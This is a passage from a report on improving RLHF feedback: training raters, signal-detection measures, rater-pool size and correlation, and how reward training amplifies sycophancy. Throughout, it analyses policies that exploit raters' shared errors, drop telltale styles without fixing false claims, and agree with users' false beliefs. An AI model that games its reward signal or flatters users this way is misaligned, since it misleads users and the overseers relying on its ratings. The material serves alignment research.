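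Training may not explain the whole effect, because the trained groups also answered a different question. The researchers asked them which path had the highest score so far, or the highest possible final score, but asked untrained people which path they preferred. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the question in a separate experiment with nine people per group. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly towards the score-so-far rule, but asking which "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect. When they added tunnels that sent the van to random places, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly moved people towards another.

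This randomized experiment tested the wording of a one-line question about vans, not of guidelines for judging text. Its unintended result is a good reason to try a new instruction on a few raters before giving it to all of them.

People also followed rules that they did not fully accept. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), average agreement was 4.2 among those trained on the score-so-far rule and 6.3 among those trained on the final-score rule. Both groups followed their rule about three-quarters of the time. Training can therefore change labels without persuading the raters. This helps if the rule is right, but raters may also apply it in cases where it is wrong.

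### Applying the rule somewhere new

Raters who have studied an exploit in answers about history will need to recognise it in answers about tax. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a similar transfer by training people on the van game and then asking them to judge a spaceship's route to Earth, with different points to win and lose. People trained on the score-so-far rule followed it in 86% of their choices, compared with 60% for untrained people. People followed the final-score rule in 73% of their choices, with or without training.

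The researchers suspect that the harder rule tired people out. Those who had learned it reported more difficulty focusing, but averaged only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). They also felt less able to work out the answer, which seems a more likely reason for the failure. Training also had less to add, because the untrained group already followed this rule fairly often.

Labels that fit the rule better did not always produce a better reward function. In the original van game, reward functions fitted to labels from people trained on the score-so-far rule led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers attribute this to the rule itself, which can make the underlying rewards hard to identify. In the spaceship game, training on the final-score rule improved the learned reward function even though it did not make people follow the rule more often.

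These results show that people can learn a clear rule in one session and sometimes apply it elsewhere, but each group had only ten people. The task was also unusually favourable, because anyone who knew the scoring could work out the right answer from the screen. A rater who has learned that false answers are often emphatic can't work out in the same way whether a particular emphatic answer is false.

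### Rubrics for sycophancy

Some recent work gives people written criteria for sycophancy without testing whether the criteria improve their judgment. In a pilot for *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators used a rubric to classify 48 conversations. They judged whether the user had given a cue, whether the reply had shifted to suit it, and whether the reply was worse as a result. Pairs of annotators reached the same final classification 86.1% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.67.

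This is reasonable agreement for a difficult concept, but two of the three annotators co-wrote the paper, and nobody classified the conversations without the rubric. Agreement also doesn't show that the annotators were right. The paper presents the result as preliminary evidence that people can apply the framework.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) nearly provides the materials for a proper trial. It reports studies in which people recruited online judged answers that differed in length, structure, jargon or sycophancy. The general instructions required close attention and a detailed justification, but included no warning about these faults. A researcher could repeat the studies with a second group that first practised on examples of the faults.

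A trial of training raters to spot excessive agreement would have to include replies that rightly agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three public preference datasets, the replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Raters trained to distrust agreement could easily mark down many good answers.

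### Warning people about rating errors

Employers have a similar problem when supervisors rate their staff. Two common faults are leniency (giving marks that are too high) and halo (letting a general impression influence every mark). For example, a supervisor who likes a cheerful salesman may also rate him highly for record-keeping. Rater error training describes these faults, shows examples and tells raters to avoid them.

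Training raters to recognise known errors changes their ratings but does not necessarily make them better. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), college students watched videos of actors performing two jobs. The scripts set how well the actors did on each aspect of the job, so the researchers could measure the ratings' accuracy. Training reduced the halo effect but did not improve accuracy.

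Bernardin and Pence went further in a 1980 paper, *Effects of Rater Training*, and argued that such training creates new response sets (habits of marking) and decreases accuracy. Raters learn to give lower marks and to vary the marks for different qualities, whether or not the employee's work varies. If an employee is good at everything, a rater anxious to avoid halo may find a weakness to mark down.

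Researchers had often treated less halo and leniency as a sign of better ratings. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* tested this by combining data on 1,096 people from ten studies, and the average correlation between measures of these errors and of accuracy was just 0.05. A developer could make the same mistake by treating a fall in raters' approval of emphatic answers as a sign of better judgement. The fall would show that the raters had understood the training, but they might be no better at recognising false answers.

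### Practising until standards match

Frame-of-reference training teaches people what good and bad work look like. A trainer defines each quality and describes typical behaviour at each level. Trainees then watch a practice video, rate it and compare their ratings. Finally, the trainer reveals the experts' score and explains the reasons for it. One version takes about 45 minutes.

Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. The accuracy training resembled what researchers now call frame-of-reference training. It made ratings more accurate and less lenient, while error training reduced halo without improving accuracy. People who had both did worse than those who had accuracy training alone, so it would be risky to assume that warning raters about typical mistakes is harmless.

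Two later reviews found that frame-of-reference training improves rating accuracy. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared the effects of four kinds of training on halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observational accuracy. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies.

Frame-of-reference training had no significant effect in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, where Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive either this training or none before they assessed trainees' stitches and knots. Surgeons may already share standards for this work, which would leave little for training to add, but the trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

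In this research, accuracy usually means closeness to scores that experts have agreed on. OpenAI relied on the same idea in 2020 when it told new summarization raters which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Experts can judge how a manager handles a meeting by watching it, but even a historian may need to look up the year a ship sank. For factual answers, someone would have to check every practice example against sources before training. The examples should also include emphatic answers that are true and calm ones that are false, or trainees will learn to judge by tone.

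### Teaching people to detect lies

Research on detecting lies is closer to the problem of false confidence, because the person judging often can't check the claim. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from more than 24,000 people and found that untrained judges are right 54% of the time. They correctly classify 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so they lean towards believing what they hear.

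Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, combined 30 studies comparing trained people with a control group. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, which puts the average trained person ahead of about 63% of untrained people. The gain is modest and may be somewhat inflated, because the effect was 0.37 in published studies and 0.20 in unpublished ones.

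Only 11 of the studies reported results for lies and truths separately. Average accuracy on lies rose by 0.42 standard deviations. The average change on truths was 0.06, too small to distinguish from no effect. On average, people seem to have learned to catch more lies without wrongly accusing many more honest speakers, but the results for truths varied widely. Accuracy on truths fell significantly in three of the studies and rose significantly in six.

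Much of the difference seems to depend on what people learned to look for:

| Aim of training | Change in accuracy on lies | Change in accuracy on truths |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting signs of lying | +0.55 | −0.05 |
| Spotting signs of truthfulness | +0.25 | +0.78 |

Some of this may be a change in what people are inclined to answer. Hauch and colleagues could not test that directly, because most studies did not report how often people answered "lie" or "truth". They do describe an experiment by Masip and colleagues (2009) that deliberately taught people uninformative cues, presented as signs of either lying or honesty. Those taught signs of lying called more statements lies, and those taught signs of honesty called more statements true.

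Some real training programs have also taught people the wrong signs of lying, telling them to watch for more of certain behaviours that, according to later research, liars show less often. A developer's list of failure patterns could contain similar mistakes, particularly if the developer based it on a few memorable bad answers without comparing them with good ones.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) examines whether people detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong signs or because good signs hardly exist. Training can correct the first problem but does little about the second. Hauch and colleagues' results suggest that both matter. Training on body language, voice or both, which barely differ between liars and honest people, had an effect of only 0.28, while training on the content of what people said had an effect of 0.65. Telling people only whether each judgment was right or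 wrong had an effect of 0.19, perhaps because they still didn't know what they had missed.

Training sessions had a measurable benefit only when they lasted more than 20 minutes. Training with written instructions helped, possibly because people could reread them, but lectures or videos alone did not. Practice examples made no difference on average, which is surprising given their role in frame-of-reference training. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the studies differed in many other ways.

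It is not clear how long the benefit lasts. Hauch and colleagues give no estimate of how fast it fades, and they recommend follow-up tests after different delays, as well as repeated training sessions for professionals. Until someone runs such tests on raters, a developer who trains them once has little reason to assume that the effect will last through months of labeling.

### Better judgment or greater strictness

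Suppose raters see 100 false answers and 100 true ones, and cannot look anything up. Seventy of the false answers and 40 of the true ones are emphatic. Before training, the raters mark down 40 of the false answers and 20 of the true ones. After learning to penalize emphatic wording, they mark down every emphatic answer and accept every calm one.

After training, the raters catch 70 false answers instead of 40, but they pass the other 30 because those are calmly worded. They also mark down 40 true answers because those are emphatically worded, twice as many as before. A developer who tested the raters only on false answers would be delighted with the improvement and miss the increase in true answers marked down.

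To find out whether judgment has improved, the developer has to report two rates separately. The hit rate is the share of false answers that raters mark down, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true answers that they mark down. A standard way to combine them is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A rater who can't tell false answers from true ones has a d′ of 0, however many answers she marks down. If she becomes stricter without judging any better, both rates rise and d′ stays roughly the same.

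| Raters | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 20% | 0.6 |
| After learning to penalize emphasis | 70% | 40% | 0.8 |
| Stricter, with no better judgment | 70% | 47% | 0.6 |
| Better judgment, with no more false alarms | 70% | 20% | 1.4 |

In this example, the training improved judgment slightly, because false answers were more often emphatic than true ones. But most of the increase in hits came from raters becoming stricter, which can lower accuracy when most answers are true. If one answer in ten were false and the two rates stayed the same, the raters would have been right 76% of the time before training and 61% after.

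Raters in RLHF usually choose between two answers, so a rater who marks every answer down equally will still pick the same one from each pair, and the reward model will learn the same differences in score. The rater's choices will change if they penalize only emphatic answers.

A test of rater training needs some pairs in which the true answer is more emphatic and some in which the false answer is. For example, untrained raters who like emphasis might choose the true answer 80% of the time when it is more emphatic, but only 40% of the time when the false answer is. If training made them dislike emphasis instead, their accuracy could rise from 40% to 80% on pairs with an emphatic false answer and fall from 80% to 40% on the others. Over equal numbers of both kinds, their accuracy would stay at 60%.

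### When the policy can change its style

The experiments on employees, lies and raters all used material that did not adapt to the people judging it. Some speakers could earn money by lying well, but they could not study what the judges had learned and try again, which is close to what a policy can do in RLHF.

With the raters who mark down everything emphatic, the policy can earn more reward by writing calmly, which removes an irritating style but need not correct any false claims. If the policy drops emphasis altogether, those raters' hit rate falls from 70% to zero, even though they remember their training. Their false-alarm rate also falls to zero, so true answers are no longer marked down for their tone.

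The most successful lie-detection training would probably transfer badly for the same reason. Programs that focus on content often teach people that true accounts tend to be logical and detailed, and that honest speakers correct themselves or admit gaps in their memory. It takes effort for a person to keep up an invented story with all these features, but a language model can easily add a plausible detail or a modest admission to a false answer, as it did with the storm in the Vasa example.

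Training should remain effective longer when a fault is hard to hide without fixing it. If raters learn to open every link, they will stop rewarding invented links, and a policy that keeps citing sources will have to cite real ones. It could still cite a real page that doesn't support its claim, so raters would need to read the page as well. Training raters to spot contradictions between paragraphs should also work well, because the policy can't easily remove a contradiction while leaving both statements in place.

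The KL penalty or an early end to training may keep the policy from adapting completely. A developer can measure how much of the benefit remains by testing trained and untrained raters on the new policy's outputs, with someone else checking the facts. The old practice examples, like Scale's fixed test questions in 2019, are no use for this, because the raters in the example would still catch 70% of the false answers in the old set after they had stopped catching any in the new policy's outputs.

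## Theory: what a larger or rotating pool can and cannot remove

A developer can hire more raters or replace its current ones instead of retraining them. Both changes address mistakes that differ from rater to rater. A simple model shows how much of an exploit remains after either change.

### Splitting approval into parts

Write rater i's approval of an output as a sum:

approvalᵢ = quality + shared error + group error + idiosyncratic errorᵢ

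Group error is a mistake shared by raters who have the same vendor, culture or guidelines. If one vendor taught its raters to favor long answers, that would be group error, whereas one rater's fondness for the storm in the Vasa example would be idiosyncratic.

Now average the approval of n raters from one group. Their idiosyncratic errors are independent, so they partly cancel, and the variance of the total error is

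v = shared variance + group variance + (idiosyncratic variance) / n

Every rater in the group makes the other two errors, so averaging doesn't reduce them.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that the average of m independent labels is an unbiased estimate of the share of the population that prefers an answer, and that its variance falls as 1/m. Suppose that 70% of all potential raters would pick the wrong date for the Vasa. A sample of 100 labels will usually put the figure between 61% and 79%. A larger sample will come closer to 70%, but it won't correct the date. Majority voting raises the error rate from 70% for a single rater to 97% for a group of 21 independent raters.

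*BA-DPO* (2026) explains why a policy can learn one kind of error and not the other. A bias common to all annotators depends only on the prompt and the answer, so the policy's implied reward can include it. An individual's deviation from that bias depends on who is judging, which the policy never observes. (This concerns what a policy could learn. In the paper's experiments, a separate parameter for annotator bias absorbed the common part instead.)

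### Choosing the best of 100 outputs

To see the effect on an exploit, suppose a developer generates 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest average approval, as a crude stand-in for training. The variances in this example are invented: 1 for quality, 0.3 for shared error, 0.7 for idiosyncratic error and 0 for group error.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Approval has a standard deviation of √(1 + v), so the chosen output's approval is about 2.51 × √(1 + v) above average. Some of that is quality and some is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied training against imperfect reward models, gives the rule for dividing it: each part contributes in proportion to its variance. The error in the chosen output is therefore

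2.51 × v / √(1 + v)

| Raters | Quality of chosen output | Shared error | Idiosyncratic error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 1.24 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 2.09 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 2.17 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 |

Increasing the pool from one rater to five removes about half of the error, while increasing it from 20 to an unlimited number removes very little. The shared error in the chosen output rises as the pool grows, because selection depends less on individual tastes and more consistently favors whatever all raters like. A developer who enlarges the pool should expect better outputs overall, but slightly more of the exploits that fool everyone.

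The calculation assumes that its terms are independent and normally distributed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) makes similar assumptions about quality and noise in analyzing the choice of the best of several outputs. Under these assumptions, harder selection always raises quality, though by less than it raises approval. *Scaling Laws* notes that its experiments contradict this, since the true reward eventually fell as the measured reward kept rising. Real exploits can therefore be worse than the table shows, for example if a few outputs have enormous errors or if the most persuasive answers tend to be false.

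Few outputs in RLHF get 20 labels each. The reward model averages raters' judgments by fitting a single set of scores to many people's choices on different prompts, so one rater's taste for storms cancels only if other raters also judge answers with storms in them. The number of labels each person supplies also matters. If one of 20 raters supplies half the labels and the others share the rest equally, the pool averages out idiosyncratic error only as well as 3.8 raters supplying equal numbers of labels would.

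### What new raters would notice

In the same model, five raters score the chosen output 3.01 points above average. Five held-out raters would score it about 2.72, because they don't share the first group's personal tastes. Its quality is only 2.09, so the first group's score is 0.92 points too high. A developer could find 0.29 points of that error by using the held-out raters, but someone with sources would have to find the rest.

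OpenAI got similar results for InstructGPT from held-out raters and from the raters who supplied its training data. This is therefore good evidence that the policy had not merely learned a few people's tastes, but almost no evidence about mistakes that both groups would make.

### Hiring more raters or replacing them

Diversifying a pool means having many different people label at the same time, while rotating it means replacing the raters between rounds of labeling. The effect of rotation depends on what the developer does with the old labels.

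Suppose there are four rounds with five new raters in each. If the developer trains the last reward model on all the labels, rotation is equivalent to a pool of 20, and the error in the example falls from 0.92 to 0.73. If the developer keeps only the latest labels, the error stays at 0.92 in every round. The idiosyncratic part of the error changes each round, so the policy has to learn a new set of tastes, but every shared exploit keeps its full reward.

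Replacing a rater may not remove the habits the policy learned from her. If she liked mentions of storms, her replacement will probably be indifferent to them and so won't mark them down. A policy that starts from the previous round's version could keep mentioning storms unless the KL penalty pulls it back.

Keeping all the labels is therefore usually better when rotating raters, but if the guidelines also change, the old labels still reflect the old guidelines' mistakes. A developer who changes both could have the new raters relabel some of the old outputs under the new guidelines, which costs more but avoids having to choose between keeping and discarding the old labels.

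Another possibility is to keep the old reward models and average their scores, which Wolf and colleagues tried in their repeated training runs. With small reward models, the average did not perform significantly better than the latest model alone. With models about twice as large, by the fourth round it came close to the results of pooling all the labels. But the same simulated rater labeled every round, so the experiment did not test rotating raters.

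Rotation has one practical advantage that the model leaves out, which is that newcomers may notice a style that long-serving raters have stopped seeing. But a developer could get this benefit without replacing anyone by asking a few outsiders to look for exploits.

### Group error and common guidelines

Now suppose that 0.2 of the 0.3 in shared variance is group error from one vendor's training. Twenty raters from that vendor leave an error of 0.73 in the chosen output, and even an unlimited number would leave 0.66. If the developer instead hires five raters from each of four vendors whose group errors are independent, the group variance falls to 0.05 and the error to 0.43. Spreading the same number of raters across groups can evidently reduce error much more than adding raters to one group.

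This fails if all four vendors use the same faulty guidelines. The raters then share the same error, and rotating them under those guidelines will not remove it. If OpenAI's request for humility did lead raters to reward hedging, as its researchers suspected, new raters given the same request would probably have rewarded it too. Rewriting the guidelines could reduce this error in a pool of any size, if raters can apply the new rule.

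A developer could also give different raters different wordings of the guidelines. Errors caused by any one wording would then partly cancel, and comparing the labels would show which wording caused them. However, some raters would work under worse rules than others.

To separate group error from idiosyncratic error, a developer needs several people from each group to judge the same outputs, and must record who gave each label. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that public datasets of this kind are scarce. Shared error is even harder to measure, because raters who all make the same mistake agree with each other.

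### Raters whose errors are correlated

A formula from survey statistics summarises how much independent information a pool provides. If each pair of raters' errors has a correlation of ρ, then n raters count as

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between raters' errors (ρ) is 0.1, 40 raters count as about 8 independent ones, and no number of raters counts as more than 10. In the example with 100 outputs, each rater's errors have a total variance of 1, of which 0.3 is shared by all raters, so ρ is 0.3. Twenty raters then count as 3.0, and even an unlimited pool counts as only 3.3. Two excellent raters will agree most of the time because they are both right, but this agreement doesn't raise ρ.

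*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested the formula on a panel of nine AI judges whose average correlation was 0.391. The panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and the first five judges provided 90% of that. It was 7.6 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been. Panels of human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. A developer who replaces varied human raters with several AI judges may therefore lose independence, even if each judge is accurate.

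### The effect of raters' working conditions

Correlated errors could also come from the work itself. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that distressing material, high quotas and insecure contracts may change what raters reward, and that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. For instance, a rater who has spent the week reading conversations about self-harm might favor a reply that only soothes a grieving user over one that also suggests practical help.

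They apply the formula to 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each cluster. The 1,000 raters then count as about 48. Doubling the size of every cluster would raise this only to about 49, whereas doubling the number of clusters would raise it to about 96. (The calculation assumes clusters of equal size and one label per rater.)

Correlation makes the pool's average less reliable but doesn't by itself bias it, whereas a systematic shift does. Suppose raters give 20% of the labels under strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. The pool's preference for that reply then rises by 3 points, whatever the correlation. If it rises from 50% to 53%, full training with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of the comforting reply by 3.3.

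This remains a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, and that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling. They propose testing whether preferences drift with time on task or with recent exposure to sensitive prompts. Preferences that stayed stable after accounting for the topic, the model version and the guidelines would count against the hypothesis.

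If they are right, replacing the raters would help only until the same conditions affected the new ones. Limiting how much distressing material each person sees would probably be better.

### How agreement with the user gets amplified

The effect of a shared bias on a policy is clearest for sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this effect from raters' choices to the trained policy, assuming unlimited labels, a reward model that can fit any pattern, and training that reaches the known optimum.

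They begin with the policy and take the reward as given. Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, and let the rest correct him. At the optimum, the share of agreeing answers changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the average over corrections, and Z is the average over all answers. This is equivalent to a covariance between agreeing with the user and exp(r/β). Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

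For example, suppose the starting model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points above every correction. This gap corresponds to raters choosing agreement 55% of the time. With β at 0.1, full training raises the share of agreeing answers to 65%. If the starting model had agreed only once in a thousand answers, the share would still be below 1%. A very low starting rate is therefore good protection against this bias, as it was against copying in the 2019 summarization experiments.

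Light training shifts the policy towards whichever answers score higher on average, agreeing ones or corrections. Heavy training can shift it the other way. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 2. Agreeing answers then average only 0.2, so light training favours corrections. Under heavier training, with β at 0.1, the policy moves towards the rare, highly persuasive agreeing answers that score 2. A test early in training might miss this reversal.

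Shapira and colleagues show that the gap in average scores comes only from mixed pairs, which compare an agreeing answer with a correction. The bias is the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs. If the reward model can match raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers score higher on average when the bias is positive and lower when it is negative. If the model can't match them exactly, the bias has to be large enough to outweigh the error in the fit.

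Because this is an average of log-odds, a majority of raters or pairs doesn't determine its sign. Suppose raters prefer agreement 55% of the time on nine pairs in ten, but reject it 95% of the time on the tenth. The average is slightly negative, so light training would reduce agreement. A few cases in which raters firmly reject a false belief can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement, which is a good reason to collect comparisons where raters can easily recognise the falsehood.

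More labels from the same kind of rater would only make the estimate of this average more precise. To change its sign, a developer has to change how raters judge mixed pairs or recruit raters who judge them differently. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) goes further, arguing without new experiments that no amount of preference data can cure sycophancy and that raters should instead report what is wrong with an answer. But a rater who shares the user's false belief still won't report it as an error.

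### Raters who judge replies to their own messages

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder to the user or because they share the user's belief. If shared belief is an important reason, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Anthropic's raters in the helpfulness project did both, as do ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up.

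Suppose half the raters hold one view on a disputed question, half hold the opposite view, and each prefers replies that match her view. If they label replies to their own messages, every label favors agreement with the user. If the developer instead gives each conversation to another rater at random, half the labels favor agreement and half favor disagreement, so the bias cancels even though the raters' opinions are the same. A politically balanced pool would not solve the problem when raters label replies to their own messages, because the policy could earn approval from both sides by agreeing with whoever wrote the message.

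Assigning conversations to other raters is easy, and the argument for it is convincing, but Shapira and colleagues only conjectured its effect and did not test it. Changing raters would also do little about a misconception that nearly everyone holds, or about raters who find agreement kinder.

To test the later steps, they took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge, and generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

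This supports the account of how a reward changes behavior. It is weaker evidence about raters, since the experiments did not examine the labels behind those reward models. Some of the higher scores could come from reward models that mispredict what people prefer.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction to the reward. It penalises agreement with a false belief just enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.2 points. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect such agreement during training, which may be as hard as teaching raters to recognise it.

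### An analogy from reward models

There are no comparable experiments with larger and smaller human pools, but *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested something similar with reward models. It combined the scores of five reward models trained on the same human labels. In some sets, all five started from the same pretrained model. In others, each started from a model pretrained separately, with a different random starting point and a different sample of text.

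In one experiment on Reddit summaries, researchers chose the highest-scoring of several outputs and had a larger reward model compare it with an ordinary summary. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model did the scoring, 87.3% with five from the same pretraining run, and 90% with five from separate runs. This fits the idea that a pool gains more from members of different groups than from additional members of one group.

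But five exploits survived in every kind of set. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, about half of its answers came to be written as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. All five reward models gave these changes higher scores, so averaging their scores could not remove the exploits.

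The analogy has limits. The five models were trained on the same labels, so they would all have learned any mistake the raters made, whereas a developer can deliberately hire people with different knowledge. The excess of lists also seems to come from reward models misjudging unfamiliar outputs, since raters had shown no clear preference for lists. People who saw an assistant answer everything with a list might well object. But raters read the same websites and talk to each other, so even a large pool may not provide many independent judgments.

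Later work has often looked for combinations that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some in which several scoring parts share a network. Because they share a network, these parts would presumably have more errors in common, as raters hired from a single vendor do.

A method for combining reward models might also work for groups of raters. A developer could fit a separate reward model to each group and lower an output's score when the groups disagree. This would penalize exploits that fool only some groups, but also good answers on which people reasonably differ. Eisenstein and colleagues tried similar rules for combining their reward models and found that the results were usually close to those from a plain average.

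### What the raters are supposed to contribute

So far we have treated quality as a fixed target and every departure from it as an error. That is reasonable for factual questions, such as the year a ship sank, but less so for questions of taste or politics. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the value of a diverse pool depends on which of three roles the raters play.

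Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to examine. Quality then means whatever the designers would have chosen. Diversity has no value in itself, and a pool of people who resemble the designers might even do better. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI wrote that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences and generally hired raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Choosing raters this way removes idiosyncratic error efficiently, but the raters then share the researchers' mistakes.

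Raters may instead supply evidence about something the designers don't know. If the question is factual, diversity helps when it brings in different knowledge. A wheelchair user may notice a flight of stairs in the directions to a "step-free" station entrance when twenty other raters miss it. Averaging the ratings could then hide the one correct judgment. If the question is what a community finds offensive, the pool should represent that community, and the differences between raters that the earlier formula counts as idiosyncratic error are part of the answer.

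Anthropic's helpfulness project fits this second role in Coyne's view. The researchers did not select raters for agreement, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. This was sensible for individual tastes, but not for mistakes that many raters make, such as approving of dead links.

Finally, raters may have authority to decide how a system should behave because they represent the public. In that case, they should be a random or representative sample, and the developer should not dismiss them for disagreeing with its staff. This limits what the developer can call an exploit. If a representative group prefers that an assistant stay out of a political dispute, the developer can't treat that preference as a labeling error merely because its researchers would have decided otherwise.

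Coyne recommends a separate labeling process for each kind of question, with designers deciding on style, knowledgeable people judging facts and a representative group settling political controversies. How to combine their judgments remains an open question. Flattery is hard to assign to one process, because praise for a business plan is partly tone and partly a claim that the business will work. A developer who treated such praise only as a matter of style would have no reason to consult anyone who knew the industry.

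## Measurements of rater pools

A larger or rotating rater pool can only remove errors that differ from rater to rater, so its value depends on how much of what a reward model learns is specific to the raters who labeled its training data. Developers can estimate this by training a reward model on some raters' labels and testing it on labels from others.

### InstructGPT's five groups

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers for InstructGPT, compare outputs and judge the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues split these labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels from four groups and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labelers in the held-out group.

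Guessing would be right half the time, so the share of the useful accuracy that carried over to new people is

(69.6 − 50) / (72.4 − 50) = 0.875

or seven eighths. (The margins of error are 0.9 and 0.4 points, which allow anything from about 82% to 93%.) If the 72.4% includes comparisons on which the reward models had trained, some of the gap comes from memorized examples, and even less of it from raters' tastes.

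The missing eighth roughly measures what was specific to the training raters. The other seven eighths include the raters' shared errors as well as their good judgment.

A small gap in accuracy can also hide a preference that strongly affects the policy. Suppose eight of 40 raters choose a reply with a bulleted list over the same reply without one 70% of the time, and the other 32 have no preference. The whole pool then chooses the list 54% of the time. A reward model that has learned this will correctly predict about 54% of the pool's choices on such pairs, and 50% of the choices of new raters who have no preference. If one pair in ten is like this, the overall gap in accuracy is only 0.4 points. Yet with β at 0.1, full training would multiply the policy's odds of using a list by about five.

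The held-out raters also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. They came from the same vendors as the training raters but had not taken the screening test that OpenAI used to choose those raters, so their preference is a slightly stricter check than a second screened group's would have been.

The test was still fairly easy because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so a policy could keep several odd habits from its raters and beat GPT-3 anyway. People from the same vendors may also have worked on similar projects and picked up the same standards. The researchers called the experiment preliminary and wanted more work on broader groups of users and on questions where people disagree.

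Another limit of the five-group test is that most of the comparisons showed outputs of supervised models, which had not been trained against a reward model. RLHF rewards a policy for the kinds of answer that the reward model overrates, so the policy's outputs may depend much more on the tastes of particular raters.

An experiment by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to testing this. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored the results with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores until a policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the independent one. Larger reward models were more robust to this training than smaller ones.

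But the researchers do not describe dividing the comparisons by rater, so the same people probably labeled both halves. If so, the divergence mostly reflects errors in fitting the reward models. If they had put different raters in each half, as OpenAI did with its groups, the experiment would have shown how far a policy exploits one pool's tastes.

### About 20 people and 80% of the labels

Bai, Jones and colleagues let Mechanical Turk workers talk to the assistant and found that roughly 20 of them had supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers judged these workers by the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and kept working with those who did well.

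The pool's effective number of raters, as far as idiosyncratic error is concerned, is

effective number = 1 / (sum of squared shares)

If each of the 20 supplied 4% of the labels, they add 20 × 0.04² = 0.032 to the sum of squared shares. Even if each remaining label came from a different person, the effective number could not exceed 1/0.032, or about 31. It would be lower if the 20 supplied unequal shares of the same total. If five supplied 10% each and fifteen supplied 2% each, the effective number would be at most 18.

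These figures describe the pool when Anthropic chose its preferred workers. Anthropic later hired more people through Upwork, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists 115 annotators for the dataset that Anthropic published. But if the same 20 people still supplied 80% of the labels, the effective number of annotators would be at most 31.

For a dataset as a whole, 31 is not necessarily too few. In the model of the previous section, 20 equal raters already left very little idiosyncratic error. There is also a hint that averaging worked at Anthropic. Its researchers agreed with individual crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, but they agreed slightly more often with the largest reward model, even though its training had taught it to predict the crowdworkers. The likely reason is that fitting one model to many people's labels cancelled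 some of their individual lapses. (The check covered about 320 comparisons, and the researchers suspected that these were not typical.)

The effective number of raters can be much smaller for any one subject. Anthropic's raters chose what to talk about, and only one person judged each pair of replies. If just one prolific rater asks about gardening, and she likes any reply that mentions compost, no other rater's labels on gardening will offset her preference. Bai, Jones and colleagues discouraged repetition and thought that experienced workers might have drifted towards more esoteric conversations, which would make subjects with only one rater more common.

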